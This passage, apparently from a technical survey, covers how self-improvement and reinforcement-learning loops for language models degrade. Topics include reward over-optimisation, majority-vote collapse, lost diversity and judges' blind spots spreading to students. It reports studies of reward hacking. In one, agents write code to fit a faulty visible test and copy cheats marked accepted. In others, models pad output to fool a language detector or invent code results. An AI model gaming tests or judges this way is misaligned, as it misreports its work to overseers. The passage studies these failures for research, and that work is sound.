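Most of the training loops described so far ran for only a few rounds. In several longer runs, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, sometimes below where it started. At least four problems can cause this, and an accuracy curve alone doesn't show which one is responsible. A developer who saves a checkpoint every round can tell them apart with these tests.

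| Problem | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation: the model exploits errors in the score | Rescore saved outputs with a more reliable measure | The training score rises while the reliable score falls |
| Loss of diversity: the model keeps fewer ways of solving a problem | Sample many attempts per question and count the different correct solutions | The count and pass@k fall, even if pass@1 holds up |
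| Self-confirmation: the model grows surer of its own mistakes | Follow labelled questions on which the starting model's favourite answer was wrong | The same wrong answers become more common |
| Regression on abilities that nobody measures | Run a fixed set of unrelated tests on every checkpoint | Other scores fall while true performance on the training task rises |

A run can have several of these problems at once.

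### A rising score and falling quality

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure how true quality changed.

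Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. True quality, measured from its starting level, followed one curve for best-of-$n$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the judge's errors outweigh it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to its starting level when $d$ reaches 7.4. The judge's score keeps rising well past the peak. The team chose these formulas because they fitted the data, but the best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

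Random error in the judge can't easily explain the fall. Independent, normally distributed errors would make gains smaller than they looked, as in the previous section's example of a judge with two biases, but would never reverse them. A reversal needs a different kind of error, such as large misjudgments of outputs that the starting model rarely wrote.

Better judges delayed the problem. Using larger judges, or judges trained on more comparisons, led to higher true quality, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early, because true quality depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

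*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that fits reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for response length during training didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### A collapse with a programmatic reward

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a collapse even under a programmatic reward. This is unexpected because over-optimisation requires a score that departs from the truth, which an exact checker should prevent. Qwen-2.5 models wrote code for competition problems, and a program gave 1 to code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. In one diagnostic run of the 7-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell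 to near zero by step 200.

The reward fell along with performance, so the model can't have been exploiting the tests. Lin suggests that continued training made the model rely on a narrow set of brittle patterns and overwrote its general coding ability. But the runs tracked only the pass rate, so they don't show whether the decline came from a loss of diversity or from unstable weight updates.

The main experiment used chains of ten campaigns, each with 20 training steps. In an ordinary chain, each campaign began where the last one had ended. With early stopping, each campaign instead began from the previous campaign's checkpoint with the highest pass rate, and its length was set to that checkpoint's step number plus three. The table gives the 7B model's pass rates at the end of the chain. A seed is one independent repeat of the whole chain.

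| Method | Final pass rate | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Within an average campaign, the pass rate fell about 17 points from its peak with both methods, from 34% to 17% with REINFORCE and from 37% to 20% with GRPO. GRPO ended higher because its chains kept more of their progress from one campaign to the next.

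Early stopping nearly doubled the final figure for REINFORCE. It helped less with the 3B model, raising the figure from 4.9% to 8.2%. Combined with GRPO, it added about three points on two seeds, but the third seed reached 65% in its seventh campaign and dropped to zero in its tenth. In a separate test, penalties for drifting from a reference model did not prevent the falls. The untrained 7B model scored 25.0% on held-out problems, so early stopping seems to have limited the damage without producing a lasting gain.

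These figures are noisy because each step's pass rate comes from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. Suppose a model's true pass rate stays at 20% on every problem. As with the scores in prompt search, chance alone would give its measured rate a standard deviation of 10 points, and the highest of 20 such measurements would average about 19 points above the true rate. A 17-point fall from peak to end could therefore appear in a model that never got worse. Lin averages over five steps when looking at trends, which shrinks this effect, but differences in difficulty between problems enlarge it. Noise could also explain why, on average, 78% of each fall under REINFORCE happened in a single step, since a switch to a harder problem would cause such a drop more easily than one small weight update.

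Two other results in the paper raise the same doubt. Lin restarted training for 20 steps from the supposedly collapsed checkpoint at step 150, and the pass rate averaged 24%, compared with 27% from the peak checkpoint. Lin also compared 7B models that had been through five REINFORCE campaigns with an untrained 32B model. The 7B models scored lower on one set of problems (12% against 38%) but higher on a second set (42% against 34%).

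The long diagnostic run is harder to attribute to chance, but it is a single run. Cleaner evidence comes from the security-policy experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, described earlier, in which one of two copies trained with identical settings collapsed even though the score was error-free. So an error-free score doesn't guarantee stable training. How often such training fails, and how badly, remains uncertain.

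### When the majority answer becomes the key

Without an answer key, a developer can treat the model's own most common answer as correct and reward every attempt that matches it. This can bring large early gains (see the section on students and their judges). In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued past this stage, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement between the model's attempts rose sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

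A model that always gives the same answer earns a perfect score, because its answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which the model reasoned correctly but then gave "0" as its final answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single question. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drift, the best response to the reward in each round satisfies

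$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not it is right. In the egg problem, with $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer, 26, would rise from a 50% share to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds, while the right answer, 18, would fall from 38% to 4%. Real updates move only part of the way each round, but they end in the same place as long as the majority answer never changes. When the team trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong for only three.

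This is self-confirmation, but it doesn't explain the collapse. If every question kept its original majority answer, the share of questions with a correct majority would stay the same. In the runs on many problems, the rewards instead became almost entirely wrong for several models. Those models must have moved away from their original majority answers, as Shafayat and colleagues observed directly. The later collapse is better described as over-optimisation, in which the model learns to give the same answer to every question because doing so earns reward.

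He et al. tuned five rewards of this kind, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short outputs, and rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three seeds. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on two other mathematics tests, even when the team chose problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. They found that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

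Stability also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under long training with majority voting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it is still unsettled under what conditions training without labels works.

Researchers have tested several remedies. *Co-rewarding* has the model answer both the original and a rephrased version of each question, and uses the answers to one version to score the answers to the other. Training stayed stable in runs where majority voting collapsed. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would still earn a high reward, so the method seems to make this shortcut harder to find without removing the incentive to use it. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers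 to find when accuracy peaks. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires some labels, which the training was meant to avoid.

He and colleagues also had models check their own arithmetic in a number puzzle where checking is much easier than solving, and used these checks as rewards. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered, and true performance kept rising. This result is promising, but it covers only one puzzle and two small models.

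### A shrinking range of solutions

Diversity can disappear even when every reward comes from an answer key. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which one part of the system writes questions and another learns to answer them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics for 15 rounds, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the true answer. At several checkpoints, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems not used in training.

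| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

By the last round, the number of distinct correct solutions the model produced had fallen by almost half. Its single-attempt accuracy had also fallen by a third, so the loss of variety came with no gain in reliability.

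In other runs the loss is easier to miss because the main score keeps rising. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, called this "self-improvement reversal". As Lin summarises their findings, repeated fine-tuning and preference training raised pass@1 but reduced the variety of outputs and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and the models improved mostly on easier questions. The previous section described a clear case of regression outside the main test, in which a model trained for chat got much worse at following simple rules. Lin also looked for such regression by testing trained models on C++ and on prompts in other languages, but the results don't include the 7B model's scores before training, so they can't show whether anything was lost.

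In their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute self-confirmation and loss of diversity to weak signals of improvement. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since their loop had an answer key and still lost diversity.

### Model collapse and outside data

Model collapse is a more general form of the same decay, and it can happen without any judge. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024, in models trained repeatedly on text that earlier models had generated. Suppose one document in 100 uses an unusual but correct method, and each new model trains on 100 documents sampled from the previous model. The chance that none of them contains the method is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, and rare material keeps disappearing this way in later rounds.

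Keeping the original documents in the training set can help preserve the rare method because every new model is trained on it again. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that adding real data in each round, or accumulating it alongside the generated data, can stabilise training. Filtering can make the rare method more common if the judge accepts it as correct, but if the judge rejects it, filtering removes it faster than chance would. In the regression proof by Yi and colleagues, discussed earlier, the model eventually converges to what the judge treats as correct.

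### Stopping before the decline

Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labelled questions. After each round they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then use it to measure how surprising the next round's text is, as the average negative log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$. The learnable information gain is

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

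where $D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and the small model has learned from $D_{t-1}$. If that model fits perfectly, this equals

$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how much the data have changed, and the entropies $H$ measure how varied the data are. If a new round has the same distribution as the last, the gain is zero. A loss of variety also lowers the gain.

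Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across six existing methods, the gain first fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Applying the rule raised their average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the average for the best checkpoints chosen in hindsight. Wang and colleagues also report that adding selected outside questions after the stopping point raised the average mathematics score by another 2.1 points. The model still wrote the solutions to those questions itself, so the loop had been limited partly by a lack of new problems.

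This is stronger evidence for early stopping than Lin's three seeds, but the measure detects new text whether or not the text is true. A loop that kept producing new mistakes would still show a substantial gain, so the rule can't replace a set of questions whose answers are known.

### Accepted cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also build up while the weights stay fixed, if models read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the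 time.

Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, in which a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who were not given it.

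Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Experiments with planted records confirmed that the cheat itself caused the increase. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

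The habit carried over to a new problem when the agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on continuing the conversation.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when no work was labelled and honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task as well as on what agents can see.

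An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they arrived in time. In the networks, they limited cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about a cheat the system had already accepted.

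Vaid also proposes accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Vaid tested neither idea. The experiments also don't show what would happen if a later model were trained on the accepted work, as it would be in a loop that trains on its winners.

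## Experiments that change or measure the judge's mistakes

When training goes wrong, it is hard to tell which of the judge's mistakes caused the problem, because real judges usually differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment keeps the student, the questions and the training method fixed and changes only the verdicts, for example by flipping some at random or rejecting right answers about one topic. Testing the student on new questions then shows whether it has only memorised the mistakes or generalises them.

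### Random mistakes

By the earlier odds calculation, even a poor judge is good enough if its mistakes are random and the loop runs for long enough, and experiments mostly bear this out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how GRPO changes $w$, the share of a model's outputs that are wrong. With $a$ and $b$ again as the chances that the judge accepts a right and a wrong output,

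$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2, \qquad J = a - b$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Both are positive, so the direction of learning depends only on $J$. If $J$ is above zero, errors die out, though more slowly when $J$ is small. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is below zero, the wrong outputs take over. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with noisy scores, learning did reverse at about $J = 0$.

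Slower learning can still produce a worse model, because real training runs don't continue indefinitely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that with a $J$ of 0.3 this model finished at 14.6% when most mistakes were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections. Without noise, it reached 20.8%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. In their main test, a flip inverted every test result for all attempts at a problem, so the best attempt looked like the worst. If that happens with probability $p$, an attempt's expected advantage is

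$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

which leaves 60% of the signal at 20% noise. The average score on held-out problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within a point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply from 40%. There were only 90 held-out problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The form of the noise also mattered. Independently flipping only 10% of individual test results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854. The effect of noise also varies by model. In work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had flipped scores, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

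Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, and note that this doesn't represent a persistent blind spot. They also tried replacing the tests with learned judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, a far bigger loss than 30% random noise caused. Each figure comes from a single run, and the smaller judge may simply have made more mistakes.

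### Mistakes that a student can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic mistakes by the judge on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed the correct answers, so the researchers could add one kind of mistake at a time and track the true score throughout.

Rejecting right answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the models switched format. Even a judge that rejected everything in English didn't stop them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B padded its responses with repeated English words until the language detector misclassified them.

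Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the judge accepted any output containing "Certainly", OLMo learned to open with that word and stalled at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under correct scoring. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had started writing Python-like code followed by a made-up result, as though the code had run.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by asking how outputs with the trigger would have fared under correct scoring. If $S$ is the set of outputs that contain it and $A^*$ is the advantage under correct scores, the conditional advantage is

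$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

Suppose two of four attempts are right, so each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the trigger appears only in the two wrong attempts, $C$ is −1, and rewarding the trigger teaches the model to fail. Common triggers led to collapse when $C$ was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ tended to disappear before they did any harm.

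The judge's initial error rate predicted the final results poorly. A judge that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one caused a plateau. Restricting this tolerance to one side reduced the initial mistakes but made the final results worse, probably because the scores now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. Using correct scores on every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required correct scores on every second step. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that two measurements made before training predict which mistake training will exploit first: how often the model produces a pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

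### Which verdicts spread to new questions

These experiments scored students on the kind of task they had trained on. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to find out which verdicts change a student's behaviour on questions it has never seen. The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a student on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO and tested it on about 750 others.

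The judges included an answer key, the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five reference-free models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that gave the probability that an answer was right. When the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted everything it rated above 0.5, it approved many wrong answers, and its students learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. For the Qwen judge, this meant a rating above about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic at a rating of 0.96.

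A judge's wrong verdicts on single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge approved its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised answers that this judge accepted. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. As a check, Yue and Vance built a judge that approved a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After its student was trained, this judge approved 83–85% of the student's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35–36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

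### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Mistakes about a recognisable kind of question did spread. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained model on 270 former states that were not in the training questions. It refused to give 98% of the 187 capitals it had known before training. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of 65 present-day countries.

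Part of that loss came from general strictness. Students trained with an answer key plus random rejections refused about half of the former-state capitals when matched for how often they abstained. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from a judge. They then set the verdicts on those 12 by hand and left the rest of the list unchanged.

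| Right answers about former states rejected in training | Llama, lenient list | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 5% refused | 31% refused | 15% refused |
| 4 of 12 | – | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | – | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

The lenient list accepted as many answers as the answer key did, so strictness can't explain the jump from 5% to 90%. The three runs in which the 12 answers were rejected lost 79% to 100% of capitals, compared with 0% to 13% in the three runs in which they were accepted. This is very direct evidence that a judge's blind spot can spread, although it concerns one narrow category.

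In another test, Yue and Vance rejected most right answers on eight easily recognised types of question, and 77–87% of the effect on the training questions carried over to new ones. When they applied the rejections to a random half of the questions of each type instead, about 4% of the effect carried over. The student seems to learn whatever rule it can identify from the question itself.

Egashira and colleagues found that systematic rejections mostly caused delays, but their students could still earn full marks for a right answer by changing its format or language. Here, a student couldn't rephrase "Constantinople" to satisfy a judge that rejected the answer itself, and could earn half a point by giving up. The earlier blind-spot calculation covered wrong answers that a judge accepts, but rejecting right answers can evidently do lasting damage too.

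### When the student goes further than its judge

The students' error rates differed from their judges'. Of the capitals that Llama knew, the strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day countries, while the student trained with that judge refused 89% and 5%. When a strict judge rejected most answers of a kind, Llama refused nearly all questions of that kind, including 62–95% of those about former-state capitals where its own judge would have accepted the answer. When the judge rejected a minority, the rejections mostly had little effect on Llama.

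This can either reduce the judge's mistakes or amplify them. On present-day capitals, the student became more reliable than its judge, a small example of the effect that the weak-to-strong experiments in the next section test for. On former states, the judge had a strong tendency to err, and the student erred almost always.

Ordinary monitoring could easily miss the change. With the Qwen judge set to accept as many answers as the answer key, Llama scored 81.0 on new questions, compared with 81.7 under the lenient judge, and gave a third as many wrong answers. But Llama also refused to name an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it had known. This average is uncertain because single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

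At the strictest setting the drop in score was clear, but neither the score nor the abstention rate showed where the loss occurred. Per 100 new questions, students trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they had known, compared with 26.6 for students trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges concentrated the refusals in certain kinds of question without increasing the total.

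The same pattern appeared in a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?" On new questions of this form, Llama students of the strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that the untrained model had answered correctly and consistently. The figure was 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with an answer key. Yue and Vance suggest counting a judge's rejections of the untrained model's consistent answers for each kind of question before training, then counting the trained model's refusals by kind of question afterwards.

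The models still knew most of the answers they had refused to give. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused, and Qwen did so in 90%. The damage was therefore much easier to undo than if the models had forgotten the answers. But four Qwen runs on another dataset ended up answering "I don't know" to every question, and those models had lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Their judge was an answer key that rejected over a third of right answers because the wording didn't match, so even an answer key can cause this kind of failure.

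### Juries of judges

Having several models vote can correct one model's mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them share. Yue and Vance trained students with a majority vote of five judges from different companies, again set to accept 35% of answers. The judges shared the mistake, and the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 right answers about former states. Students trained with it refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of the capitals they had known.

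The jury was a better classifier than its members. On Qwen's answers, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges. A jury might therefore be usable at a looser setting, where it would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance did not train students with that setting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority label of 100 people served as the truth. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

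$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could get past 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Kohli measured only evaluation, but the overlap in errors fits what Yue and Vance saw in training.

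### What the judge's knowledge is worth

If a judge's blind spots spread to students, its knowledge might too. To test this, Yue and Vance compared trained students with the untrained student following a simple rule. The untrained student sampled 32 answers per question and gave its usual answer, but abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained exactly as often as the trained student did.

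Training with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and training with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Training with a judge that was shown the correct answers did best, at 1.0 point above, but that lead and Sonnet's were within the margin of error. Following each question separately, Yue and Vance estimate that the knowledge of these three judges led to about one corrected answer in a hundred. Scoring can only select among answers that the student already gives, and the judge isn't there when a new question arrives. Training was still useful, but it mostly sharpened what the student could already do, making one attempt about as reliable as a vote over 32 attempts.

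This suggested removing the judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The table shows the results of training on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and always abstaining scores 50.

| Source of the verdicts | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Known former-state capitals refused, Qwen | Same, Llama |
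|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own earlier vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

Across three datasets, the two students scored 0.2 points lower with the vote than with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). The vote failed in one of the six combinations, Qwen on TriviaQA. Qwen was overconfident there, and answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time. It learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points lower than with the key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions.

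In the long runs described earlier, models trained on their own majority answers eventually collapsed. That doesn't rule this method out, because these runs were short and the votes were fixed before training, so the student couldn't raise its reward by agreeing with itself on some new answer. Better judges still helped somewhat, since students trained on Sonnet's judgments scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on the vote.

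### Learning false claims directly

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, studied a setting where single mistakes matter a great deal. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned from a stream of claims that mixed true facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces, with lies about those people or about real facts the model already knew. A simulated judge decided which claims the model would train on, and it always gave the same verdict on the same claim.

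The share of lies the model came to assert nearly equalled the share the judge approved. When the judge was right 70% of the time, the model ended up asserting 31% of the lies.

This is compatible with Yue and Vance's finding that students barely carried single wrong answers to new questions, because Metales and Grabenheinrich tested the model on the same claims it had trained on. Yue and Vance also found memorisation on training questions. Metales and Grabenheinrich's fine-tuning is also a stronger training method than Yue and Vance's reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a sentence makes its words more probable even if the model would never have written them, whereas reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the student samples. In Yue and Vance's runs with the patternless judge, a wrong answer that the student had rarely given became its final answer on that question in 21–26%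 of cases if the judge approved it, and in 0.5% if not.

The absorbed lies also carried over poorly to reworded questions. A model trained without a judge repeated 98% of the lies about real facts when asked in the original wording, but no system tested repeated more than 37% when the questions were paraphrased. A judge's mistakes on single facts are therefore a serious problem when a developer wants to teach new facts, and a smaller one when the aim is to teach a skill such as knowing when to abstain.

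Real judges made different kinds of mistakes from the simulated judge. Microsoft's phi4 and the small Llama 3.2 accepted only 4–6% of lies about real facts, but they rejected every true new fact that came without a source. They also rejected most true updates to facts they knew, even when the prompt included a source and stated that it was correct. Students of these judges learned only about a fifth of the updates. Gupta and Joshi, however, find that learned judges more often err by accepting wrong answers.

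### Scale, task and training length

All of these training experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements on three smaller students and found that blind spots still spread, but more weakly. The effect may therefore grow with size, but such a narrow range of sizes provides little evidence about the largest models.

Many of the findings on noise also come from a single model family, Qwen. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model, of which 44 used Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random, compared with 29 when they were correct. One possible reason is that it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Noise will look harmless on a test where almost any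 training raises the score, which is one reason to value the experiments that also used Llama or OLMo.

Yue and Vance trained for only 120 steps, whereas even stable majority-vote runs collapsed after roughly 1,000. They also penalised drift from the starting model. Without the penalty, 22–94% of the students' answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. The finding that students keep their knowledge even when they refuse to answer may therefore hold only for short training that limits drift.

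The largest gap is in open-ended writing, where no one has tested whether a strict judge of essays or advice would teach a model to avoid whole subjects. Yue and Vance tried to extend the test to requests that a model might refuse as harmful, but the two judges' rejections of harmless responses did not cluster in any category. Yue and Vance therefore trained no students, because there was no blind spot to pass on.

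## Tests of whether a trained model can outdo its judge

In Yue and Vance's experiments, a student became more reliable than its judge on the capitals of present-day countries but less reliable on those of former states. Whether a student has outdone its judge therefore depends on what the test compares. The claim can mean three things, each of which needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement it needs | What could make it true |
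|---|---|---|
| The student solves more than the judge could | Have the judge answer the test questions itself, and compare its accuracy with the student's | Checking is easier than solving, or the student already holds the knowledge |
| The student is more accurate than the judge's verdicts | Score both the verdicts and the student's answers against an independent key | Random errors average out, or the judge improves during training |
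| The student is right where the judge is systematically wrong | Find kinds of question the judge repeatedly gets wrong, and score the student on new questions of those kinds | The student's own knowledge outweighs the verdicts, or outside information corrects the judge |

A student can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a judge can solve only 40% of a set of problems but correctly accepts or rejects 90% of proposed solutions. A student that learns to solve 70% of the problems solves far more than the judge can, but its answers are right less often than the judge's verdicts. Now suppose a judge labels 80% of examples correctly, and half of its errors are random and half fall in a blind spot. A student that averages out the random errors reaches 90%, which makes it more accurate than the labels, but it is still wrong about everything in the blind spot.

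It also matters what else the student learned from. Pretraining, an answer key or human marks can all supply what the judge lacks.

### Averaging out random mistakes

A student can beat a judge's verdicts by learning a pattern from many of them. Suppose 25 training cases share a pattern, and a judge mislabels each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If there are two possible labels, most of the 25 are right with probability

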